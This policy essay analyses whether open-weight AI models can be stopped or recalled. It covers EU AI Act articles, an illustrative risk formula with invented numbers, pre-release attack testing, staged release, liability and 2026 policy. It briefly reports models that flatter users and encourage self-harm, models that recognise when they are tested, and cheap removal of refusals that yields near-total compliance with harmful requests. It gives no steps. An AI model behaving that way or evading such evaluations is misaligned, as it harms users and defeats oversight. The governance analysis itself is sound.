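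A month later, on 12 October, the government said it would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks after all. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises the announcement, which mentioned protecting hospitals and utilities and learning from near misses. An amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and leaves the details to later regulations. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

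### Stop buttons and recalls in the EU

The European Union's AI Act is already law, although its duties apply in stages. TechRadar cites Article 55 of the Act as an alternative to a kill switch. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents. It has no "red button", but other parts of the Act provide for stopping or recalling an AI system.

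The stop function is in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Once these rules apply, the provider must design the system so that its overseers, who normally work for the organisation using it, can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A bank that builds a loan checker on downloaded weights can easily comply, because it controls the machine and can stop its own program. The button gives the developer of the weights no power over the bank, so it is closer to the one the European Parliament wanted on robots in 2017 than to a remote kill switch.

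Releasing an AI system as open source does not remove the stop requirement. The Act exempts systems under free and open-source licences from many of its rules, unless someone puts them on the market or into service for a high-risk purpose. A separate exemption frees providers of open general-purpose models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities. It does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The most powerful open models therefore have to meet Article 55, as hosted ones do. Mistral Large 4 might not qualify for the exemption even if it were smaller, because its licence restricts hosting the model for others.

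Recall under the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to deal with copies that other people hold. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article makes no exception for open weights. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. It does not define the recall of a model, but if the same idea applies, the provider must make a genuine attempt but need not succeed.

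For a model like Large 4, such an attempt could include deleting the files from Hugging Face, asking cloud companies to stop offering the model, publishing a warning and ending the licences of commercial hosts. None of these steps requires a mechanism in the weights, and the Act does not require the provider to build one before release. The Commission might still argue that a provider who had prepared nothing could not make a serious attempt. A register of commercial hosts and a warning list in the common inference programs would be easy ways to prepare.

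## Why the lack of a recall can raise the bar before release

No law can retrieve a copy that a stranger has already downloaded. Many people conclude that a developer should have to be surer of a model before publishing its weights than before offering it as a hosted service. This irreversibility argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some dangers of a model come to light only after release, however carefully the developer has tested it.
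2. When this happens with a hosted model, the provider can stop it and prevent much of the harm still to come.
3. When it happens with an open-weight model, nobody can stop all the copies, so more of the harm goes ahead.
4. Keeping the expected harm equally low therefore takes more assurance before an open release than before a hosted one.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn it in the same way. Better tests may not remove the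 problem, because advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns.

Supporters of open release accept that nobody can recall the copies. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

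The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that society should tolerate the same expected harm from both kinds of release. Someone who thinks open models bring larger benefits can accept all three premises and still reject a higher bar.

### An illustration with invented numbers

How much more assurance an open release needs depends on a few quantities, which a simple formula connects:

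expected added harm = m × p × L × (1 − r)

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, L is the harm if nothing stops it, and r is the share of that harm a shutdown averts. The factor m is the share of the harm that people could not already do with other models.

Suppose a regulator tolerates an expected added harm of up to 1 per cent of L. A model then passes if

p ≤ 0.01 / (m × (1 − r)).

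The numbers in the table are invented and describe no real model.

| Situation | m | r, hosted | r, open | Highest p, hosted | Highest p, open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is new and the hosted switch works well | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.1% | 9 times |
| The danger is new and the hosted switch often fails | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2% | 1.1% | 1.8 times |
| Other models already allow nine tenths of the harm | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | 11% | 9 times |

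In the first row, a hosted model is allowed a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw and an open one only 1.1 per cent. The ninefold gap is (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), so it depends only on the share of harm a shutdown averts in each case. The open model's r is above zero because repositories, cloud companies and honest users will often help with a recall.

A lower limit on p makes testing much harder. Suppose one in five models of a certain kind has a serious flaw, and the tests catch a share d of these flaws without ever raising a false alarm. If a model passes, the chance that it has a flaw anyway is

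0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8).

The tests must catch about 56 per cent of serious flaws to bring this down to 10 per cent, and about 96 per cent to bring it down to 1.1 per cent. If some flaws only show up in real use, testing may never be enough. The developer would then have to reduce the possible harm, for instance by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or keep the model hosted.

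The value of r also depends on the kind of danger. If a model invents drug dosages, hospitals will want to stop using it, so a warning might avert 60 per cent of the harm even though the weights are public. The limit for the open model then rises to 2.5 per cent, and the limit for a hosted model with r = 0.9 is only four times as high. But a criminal who wants the dangerous behaviour will ignore the warning. The irreversibility argument is therefore much stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents.

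For misuse, an open model also tends to start with a higher p, because trained refusals are easy to remove. If a model is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests, publishing the weights makes a serious flaw almost certain, and showing that the original model refuses reliably doesn't change that.

### What people could already do without the new model

Critics of strict release rules usually start with m, the marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. An open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia has a low marginal risk, even if the information sounds alarming.

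Kapoor and colleagues want anyone who warns of a danger to answer six questions. What is the threat, and who would carry it out? How large is the risk without open models? Which defences already exist? What evidence shows that open models add to the risk? How easily could people defend against that added risk? Which assumptions does the answer depend on? They checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They say those studies do not, on their own, show an added risk from open models, though they do not call the studies wrong.

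The answers vary widely by type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence in February 2024 that attackers had succeeded in using open models to automate the search for security holes in software, and attackers had long had other tools. The researchers did find clear harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but someone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and share the tuned model with people who have no image-editing skill.

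A low marginal risk leaves the ninefold gap in the formula unchanged but makes it less important. With m = 0.1, an open model can have up to an 11 per cent chance of a serious flaw and still pass, which is more than the first row allows a hosted model. The hosted limit reaches 100 per cent because, even if the flaw is certain, only a tenth of the harm is new and a shutdown averts nine tenths of that. If m falls to about 1 per cent, an open model also passes, whatever its flaws. A regulator who applies the irreversibility argument consistently should therefore leave most open releases alone.

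Much then depends on what the regulator compares the new model with. If an earlier open model can do the same thing, the comparison is easy, because nobody can withdraw the earlier model either. If only a hosted model can do it, its provider might still block the dangerous use or shut the model down. Counting everything a hosted model can do as already possible would ignore this difference. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hosted models but want them to account for how well the hosted safeguards work. When Anthropic said that Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, it was claiming, in these terms, that m was close to zero for that danger.

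The comparison can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If ten developers each publish a model that just meets the 1 per cent limit, the expected added harm totals 10 per cent of L. A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against the same fixed date rather than the previous model.

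The same report estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. A developer acting alone might therefore gain only a few months by withholding its weights before somebody else published an equivalent model. But if every developer released its weights for this reason, together they would cause the release that each calls inevitable. A rule that bound them all would delay that release for longer. Whether such a rule could bind Chinese developers is uncertain, though Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania expects that China will not want models as risky as Mythos to be open either, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

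### What open models have added to misuse so far

The clearest evidence still concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many of these models run on ordinary computers, so a recall would have little effect on them. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research that found no evidence open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed systems. That may be true of some text models, but it is hard to defend as a general claim.

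The evidence suggests that one well-studied release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, added little biological risk beyond that of models people could already download. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI tested its practical knowledge of biological risks and its ability to solve laboratory problems. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. But the best models, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated level of human experts, which illustrates how risk can build up even when each new release adds almost nothing. A good score on such a test does not mean that a novice with the model could make a weapon.

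Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, describes a test of 27 models in a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel. His team graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for information that would help terrorists. The team compared the answers with the results of equivalent web searches run by an automated agent, and found that about a third gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once.

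The safest models in Hadley's test were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi, which is open-weight. He concludes that whether a model is open or closed does not explain which models refuse, although with 23 open models and only four closed ones, the test could not have measured a small difference between the groups. A bigger difference appeared in two open models whose safeguards somebody had removed, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. These results support the irreversibility argument better than a simple ranking would, because a closed model's developer can repair weak refusals, but the altered copies stay in circulation.

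Hadley's organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 tools. The totals don't separate open models from hosted ones, so they can't show how much open release contributed.

Open models have become much more capable at cyberattacks since Kapoor and colleagues wrote, but they still trail the most capable American systems. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Hadley reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack with 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the top American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code. To estimate m from this, we would also need the result for the best earlier open model.

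Özcan and colleagues argue that the lack of a widespread catastrophe so far should not count as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, since people have had many open models for years and have mostly not caused disasters with them, but it is weak evidence that a future model with new capabilities would be safe.

### Stolen weights and late discoveries

Another objection is that a recall can also fail for hosted models. A provider can only stop a model if it notices the danger in time and still controls every copy. In the open letter, Microsoft and its co-signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

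The risk of theft can sharply lower the limit for a hosted model. Suppose a shutdown averts 90 per cent of the harm if the weights are secure and nothing if someone has stolen them, and the chance of theft is 10 per cent. Then r falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the hosted limit drops from 10 to 5.3 per cent, or from 9 times the open limit to 4.7 times. Late discovery can reduce r further. If the worst harm happens the first time somebody uses the model, a shutdown averts nothing, and both models face the same limit of 1 per cent.

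Other developers can also reproduce part of a hosted model by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI of large-scale theft from American companies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The accusation alone doesn't prove theft, and the open letter defends distillation as a normal technique when it is lawful. But if a Chinese company can copy enough of a hosted model to publish a similar one a few months later, shutting down the original will not stop the imitation.

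All this narrows the gap by lowering the hosted limit. In the table, the open limit stays at 1.1 per cent whether the hosted switch prevents 90 per cent of the harm or only 50. If the objection is convincing, it is a good reason to demand better security and more testing from hosted providers, but not to demand less from open ones.

### Benefits outside the formula

The formula counts only harm, so a regulator who relied on it alone would never see a reason to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues list several. Scientists need the weights to study how a model works, and they can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model once the company retires it. Hospitals and banks can use an open model without sending their data to anyone. Many people, instead of a few companies, get to decide what a model may say. Open weights can also reduce the risk that thousands of products share the same fault because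 they all depend on one model. Some of these benefits are limited, since much research also needs the training data, which developers rarely publish.

Nobody has a good estimate of what all this is worth. Özcan and colleagues infer it from related fields, for example a European Commission study that valued open science at €65–95 billion a year for the EU economy. That figure covers far more than AI models.

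A rough comparison is still possible. Choosing an open release over a hosted one adds

m × p × L × (r_hosted − r_open)

to the expected harm. With m = 1, p = 1 per cent and the shutdown values from the first row, this is 0.8 per cent of L. If the worst case is a wave of fraud that costs $10 billion, openness has to bring an extra benefit of more than $80 million, which a popular model might well do. If the worst case is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the extra benefit has to exceed $80 billion, close to the Commission's annual figure for all open science. Openness is therefore much easier to justify for models whose worst failures are limited, even at the same p.

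Some users see the lack of a kill switch as a benefit. In *The Kill Switch Was the Preview*, about the suspension of Fable 5, Granier accepts that advanced models are dangerous but worries more about who holds the switch and what else they might use it for. He argues that if people can leave for a model that nobody can turn off, the companies and governments that control other models have to behave better. His argument will make sense to customers who lost Fable for 19 days over a danger that many experts doubted.

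Dawn reports that the suspension increased interest in open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026. But Washington acted only in June, so most of that fall probably had other causes, such as price.

Granier would regulate what people do with a model rather than the file itself. Hospitals, lenders and companies that make DNA to order would have the duties, because they can cause or prevent the harm. This is good advice for DNA suppliers whatever the rules on release, since careful checks on orders reduce L for every model. It works less well for cyberattacks and fake images, where the attacker may not need anything from a regulated business.

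### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Supporters of open release also argue that it makes everyone safer by helping defenders. The open letter's signatories write that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. When models are open, many independent researchers can look for weaknesses and repair them. Casper and colleagues agree that open weights make such research easier and mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

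In the formula, better defence reduces L, the harm an attack can do. If open release let defenders halve L while the regulator kept the tolerated amount of harm fixed, the open limit would double from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. But attackers get the same model, so L could also rise.

Dario Amodei doubts that defenders generally have the advantage over attackers. In a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter, he gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. The case for openness is stronger for software, because a company can fix a security hole within hours of learning about it. But many hospitals and small businesses install fixes late, and attackers with the same model can exploit the hole in the meantime.

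Hosted access can also serve some defenders, as it did with Mythos 5, but then the developer, and sometimes a government, decides who counts as a defender. Outside research on an open model can improve the next version but not the copies already in use.

### When an equal rule amounts to a ban

A legislature could act on the irreversibility argument by setting a legal limit on the expected harm from a release and letting each developer choose how to stay below it. The developer of an open model could meet the limit by showing that a serious flaw is very unlikely or that the model adds little to existing dangers.

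A law that requires every developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model instead fixes r in the formula at a high value for everyone, whatever p, m and L are. A hosted provider can comply by keeping control of its servers, but a developer that publishes its weights can't comply, even if the model is harmless, because no known switch reliably survives in copies that strangers hold. The law therefore bans open release in effect, although on paper it applies equally to all developers.

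A kill-switch mandate for open weights tends to be either a ban on releasing them or a requirement with little effect. Legislators can avoid a ban by covering only the copies a developer controls, as California did when it amended SB 1047, but the mandate then does nothing about downloaded copies. Encrypting the weights would at least partly satisfy a stricter mandate, but the model would lose most of what makes it open.

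Many people see the ban as a defect, including the signatories of the open letter, who explicitly oppose prohibition, and the Open Source Initiative, which argues that restrictions in one country would leave the models available everywhere else while making them harder for that country's researchers to examine. Some of these critics have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. But Willison (2026) remarks in *Open letters about AI development* that companies had reason to fear a ban after what happened to Fable 5.

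The policy writer Dean Ball made a similar complaint about the amended SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he argued that its liability rules would still make open-source AI at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible". He wished the bill's supporters would say so openly, since many of them, by this opponent's account, saw open AI as close to a threat to all life. Ball would accept such a law if open release had become too dangerous because anyone could remove the safeguards, and a large company was going to publish anyway. He thought a bill like this would then be among the mildest responses, but he did not believe those conditions held in 2024.

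Others would stop the release of a model that is dangerous enough. Russell's "so be it" implies this, as does Bengio's advice against releasing more large pretrained models. Hadley suggests "a controlled release or none" for a highly capable model whose safeguards can be removed, although he values open models and does not oppose them in general. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describes each new open-weight model as an "uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safety standards improve substantially. She and her colleagues would still allow open release where a developer has credible evidence that it can manage the risks.

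Amodei's position lies between these. He says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants the same mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers this position defensible in principle. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the open letter. Those models are cheaper and compete with both companies.

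Applying the same test to open and hosted models could still exclude more of the open ones. If evaluators first fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, it may fail where a hosted model with the same abilities passes. But harmless open models would still pass, whereas a rule requiring a kill switch would exclude them too.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to assume when nobody knows p. Ball wants evidence of danger before the state restricts a release, which means treating p as low until somebody shows otherwise. Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before a developer publishes, which means treating it as high. The formula doesn't show which assumption is right, but it does show that the choice matters most for models with a large L and a high m, where a wrong guess about p has severe consequences and nobody can undo the release. A legislature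 that wants to forbid publication in such cases can write the ban into law and specify the level of danger at which it begins. If it requires a universal kill switch instead, it also bans harmless models and never has to specify how dangerous a model must be.

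## What stricter controls on open release would consist of

A developer can't withdraw published weights, so stricter rules for open release have to apply mostly before publication. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, made an early case for such rules in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and wanted developers to look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as special access for outside researchers.

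In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy, found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence of new risks and prepare to act on it. Monitoring is inexpensive and doesn't restrict harmless models. But the evidence may be a dangerous model that people have already downloaded, in which case the government could restrict only later models.

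Özcan and colleagues proposed a graded scheme in 2025. Most models would stay open. A model above an agreed danger threshold would go only to approved researchers, and some future models might be too dangerous to share even with them. Developers would have to show that a model is safe enough for the degree of openness they want.

### Attacking the model before release

Tests for a hosted release measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove those safeguards, so the developer has to test the model that an attacker would end up with. It first decides whom to imitate, for example two engineers with $50,000. Then it removes the refusals with free tools, fine-tunes the model on material about the danger, connects it to web search and programming tools, and measures what it can do. The model passes if

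S(Mₐ) < T for every attack a that costs at most B.

Mₐ is the model after the attack, S is its score on a test of dangerous ability, B is the attacker's budget, and T is the highest score the rule allows. Testers can't try every attack, so in practice a pass means that the model scored below T after the best attack they thought of.

OpenAI did something close to this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, when Eric Wallace and co-authors at the company trained versions of the model to be as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computers. The simplest part of such a test, removing the model's refusals, costs little. In 2023 Simon Lermen and co-authors cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1 per cent for less than $200. Measuring how much a skilled attacker could add to the model's abilities takes far more work, because it requires subject specialists and good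 training material.

The budget B should also allow for falling computing prices. Suppose an attack costs $80,000 today and the price of computing halves every two years. After six years, the same attack will cost $10,000. A hosted provider can repeat the test each year and fix the weaknesses it finds, but the developer of an open model can't change weights that others have already copied, so it has to leave a margin at release.

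An outside body should repeat at least part of the test, since the developer wants to release the model and may stop testing too early. The testers need the weights, or permission to fine-tune them on the developer's machines. Özcan and colleagues recommend the "safety case" used by the UK's AI Security Institute, a document that states a precise claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them. For an open model, the claim could be that no attack costing under $50,000 makes the model more useful for building a biological weapon than models people can already download. The testers could publish the scores but keep the attack's training material secret, because that material would save a real attacker most of the work.

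### Deciding which models the rules cover

Without a common threshold, each company sets its own. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1 the same month, and that by July the updated model outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may still have been the less dangerous model, but DeepSeek was not required to check before publishing it.

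A threshold based on dangerous abilities requires expensive tests, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation in training instead. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights active at each step and D the number of tokens in training. With 52 billion active weights, Mistral Large 4 would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 32 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. It would need 320 trillion to reach 10²⁶, the figure in California's SB 1047 and in a Chinese draft rule. The two thresholds could therefore put the same model in different categories, although neither measures what it can do.

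A threshold on training computation works better for deciding who has to run the tests, and the results can then determine what a developer may publish. Most academics and small companies would be exempt because they rarely train anything near the threshold. The threshold would miss a small model trained on a narrow collection of dangerous material, so that subject would need a separate rule.

A threshold can also rise as open models improve. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the controlled group would have shrunk as open models improved. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Such a threshold avoids restricting what everyone already has, but it rewards whoever publishes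 first, because each release makes the next one exempt.

### From a hosted service to a public download

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, then gives approved researchers closer access, and publishes the weights only if no serious problems have turned up. The developer can still shut the model down during the hosted stage, which covers its first months of use, when people are likely to discover many of its faults.

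These months are often weeks at present: 23 days for Mistral Large 4 and 11 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Suppose a fault takes six months of public use to discover, on average, and is equally likely to surface on any day until somebody finds it. The chance of finding it within t months is

1 − e^(−t/6).

That is about 6 per cent after 11 days, 12 per cent after 23 days, 39 per cent after three months and 86 per cent after a year. The six-month figure is invented, but a hosted stage of a few weeks will catch only faults that appear quickly. Hosted users also can't change the weights as an attacker would, so this stage doesn't replace the test described above.

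For the middle stage, Özcan and colleagues point to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive records to researchers who have proved their identity and accepted security rules. A researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A sandbox is safer because the weights stay on a protected machine. Researchers send experiments to it and receive the results, so they can study the model closely without being able to download the weights, but somebody has to pay for the machine and the staff who watch it.

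Academics would also be at a disadvantage, because a company that chooses who may study its model can refuse a critic or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. An independent committee should therefore decide who gets access. The middle stage also needs an end date, since a model that stays there permanently remains restricted. An article in Just Security makes the same objection to export controls on open models, arguing that requiring developers to check every customer would destroy the core of open access.

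### Checking what went into the training data

Removing dangerous material from the training data partly makes up for the lack of a kill switch, because the model never learns the material and neither do its copies. Experiments with filtered biology texts suggest that this can hold up better than trained refusals. An auditor could inspect the filter, search samples of the remaining data for forbidden topics and then attack the finished model. The developer would have to keep records from the start of training, because an auditor who arrives only when the model is finished may otherwise have none to inspect.

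Chinese developers have started to reduce dangerous abilities themselves. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's ability to attack computers before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data is a good compromise between cost and effect, but "it's not perfect". A regulator would want to know how much of the ability returns after fine-tuning, especially for cyberattacks, where filtering probably works less well than for biology.

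### Permission to publish

Under a licensing rule, the developer submits its test results and waits while a regulator with no commercial interest in the release decides whether to allow it. A medicines regulator that approves a bad product can later tell pharmacies to stop selling it. Withdrawing the licence for a model's weights would stop new official downloads and some hosting, but the regulator could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

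Regulators deciding whether to allow a release will be cautious, perhaps too cautious, because people can blame an official for a disaster that followed an approval, but hardly anyone notices the useful software that a refusal prevented. A law could limit this by setting a deadline for decisions, requiring written reasons and allowing an appeal. It also needs a rule for missed deadlines. An underfunded office that can't decide in time will block releases if silence counts as refusal, or let them through without a finished review if it counts as approval.

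A government that approves models on safety grounds can also use that power to control what they say. One that already censors chatbots could reject a model that answers political questions freely and call the rejection a safety decision. Publishing the test and the pass mark in advance would make such censorship harder to hide.

Approval can also encourage open release. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the free-market Manhattan Institute, proposes protecting the leading AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

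### Paying for what other people do with the weights

Liability works through the courts after harm has occurred, but a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it before release. Cases are harder when someone else altered the model, because a court may decide that a criminal's own actions, not the developer's, caused the harm. But stripping out refusals is so common that a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable. A statute could make the developer responsible when an attacker used a cheap method that was public at the time of release, and excuse a developer that had tested the model against such methods and reported the results honestly.

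For heavier changes, responsibility should move towards whoever made them. One possible threshold comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, which treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold applies to duties under the Act, not to damages, and removing a model's refusals would rarely take anywhere near that much computation.

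The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects most academics and volunteers. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may not qualify. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market can become liable as its manufacturer, but a criminal with a private copy doesn't sell anything and may never be found.

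Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. A company with $500 million facing a $10 billion claim can pay at most 5 per cent of it. Compulsory insurance would provide more money for victims and give an insurer a reason to examine the model. It could also exclude small developers, because there are too few past cases to calculate a fair premium.

### The same model under three regimes

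Suppose a company spent $100 million training a model. The model has passed the tests for a hosted release, and the company now wants to publish the weights. The figures that follow are invented.

Under a light regime, the company attacks its own model and publishes the results. Ten specialists work for a month at $25,000 each, and 64 rented chips run for 30 days at $3 an hour, so the test costs

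10 × $25,000 + 64 × 720 × $3 ≈ $390,000.

A middle regime adds an outside test of the same size and three months of hosted use, during which researchers can work with the weights in a sandbox. The sandbox needs the same number of chips and five staff, and costs about $800,000. A strict regime also requires a licence application, which costs $1 million, and insurance. If the insurer estimates a 0.5 per cent annual chance of a $1 billion claim, the premium has to be at least $5 million a year.

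| | Light | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | The company attacks the altered model and reports the results | An outside institute repeats the attack; hosted stage; sandbox | Audit of the training data; licence; insurance |
| Who decides on release | The company | The company, if the score is below the threshold | The regulator |
| Extra time | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months or more |
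| Extra cost in the first year | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $7.6 million |
| Who pays | The company | The company, and taxpayers if the institute charges no fee | The company, and taxpayers for the regulator |

Even the strict regime adds less than 8 per cent to the cost of training, unless the audit finds dangerous material in the data. The company might then have to retrain the model for another $100 million, so regulators have to publish the strict regime's data rules before companies start training. The company can offset some of the cost of the delay by selling hosted access while it waits to release the weights. A hospital that can't send patient records to outside servers can't use hosted access, so it has to wait for the weights without compensation.

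A university group that trained a small model for $500,000 would find even the light regime hard to afford, because the test would add 78 per cent to its costs. A threshold would exempt the group, and public money could pay for the test of a larger academic model. Companies that fine-tune other people's models would still depend on what the original developers chose to publish.

### When fewer companies hold the weights

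Longer waits and refused releases leave more customers dependent on hosted models. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how exposed these customers are. Without open alternatives, Fable 5's customers could only have moved to another company's hosted model, which the same government might also have been able to stop.

Hosted access is also more expensive. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) summarises a congressional report that found American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The report compared only hosted prices, not the cost of running a model on one's own machines. Open weights explain part of the difference because many companies can host the same model and compete on price, though Chinese developers may also be charging below cost. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models also make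 it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

These are good reasons to keep restrictions narrow, but they don't settle whether to release a model that could help thousands of people make a biological weapon, because competition between hosts would also lower the price of that help. Regulators can reduce the concentration of power without allowing such a model's weights to be published, for example by requiring its developer to license it to several independent hosts in different countries. Each host could still shut down its own copy, but no single company or government could cut off everyone. However, thieves would have more places to steal the weights from.

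### American, European and Chinese policy in late 2026

American policy is nearly the reverse of what the irreversibility argument recommends. Under a framework that the White House discussed with AI companies on 4 August, developers voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for government testing before release. Open American models are exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The government therefore tests models that developers could still withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can recall after release. One defence of the exemption is that open models are weaker. Officials may extend the review to them if their abilities improve sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which Xinhua, China's state news agency, based on American reports.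 But that review would come too late for any open model already published with those abilities.

A person can oppose both a ban on open models and this exemption. An August article in Tech Policy Press calls such a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that open models should face the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones, because ordinary use of open models also brings foreseeable dangers.

Washington otherwise promotes American open models and discourages Chinese ones. On 1 September, Congress moved forward with the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill to encourage use of American open models and publicise the risks of foreign ones, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026). In November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support for" open-weight models (HuffPost's *Huang's Return To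 Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*). Officials have also discussed making companies disclose which Chinese models they use, but as of that month had not restricted private use (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues found it still unclear what they would do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

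In the European Union, the most capable open models must meet Article 55 of the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps companies comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand. Developers decide whether to release a model without needing a licence from the Commission, but risk a fine if their assessment was poor. Under the original Act's timetable, the Commission could begin imposing these fines in August 2026.

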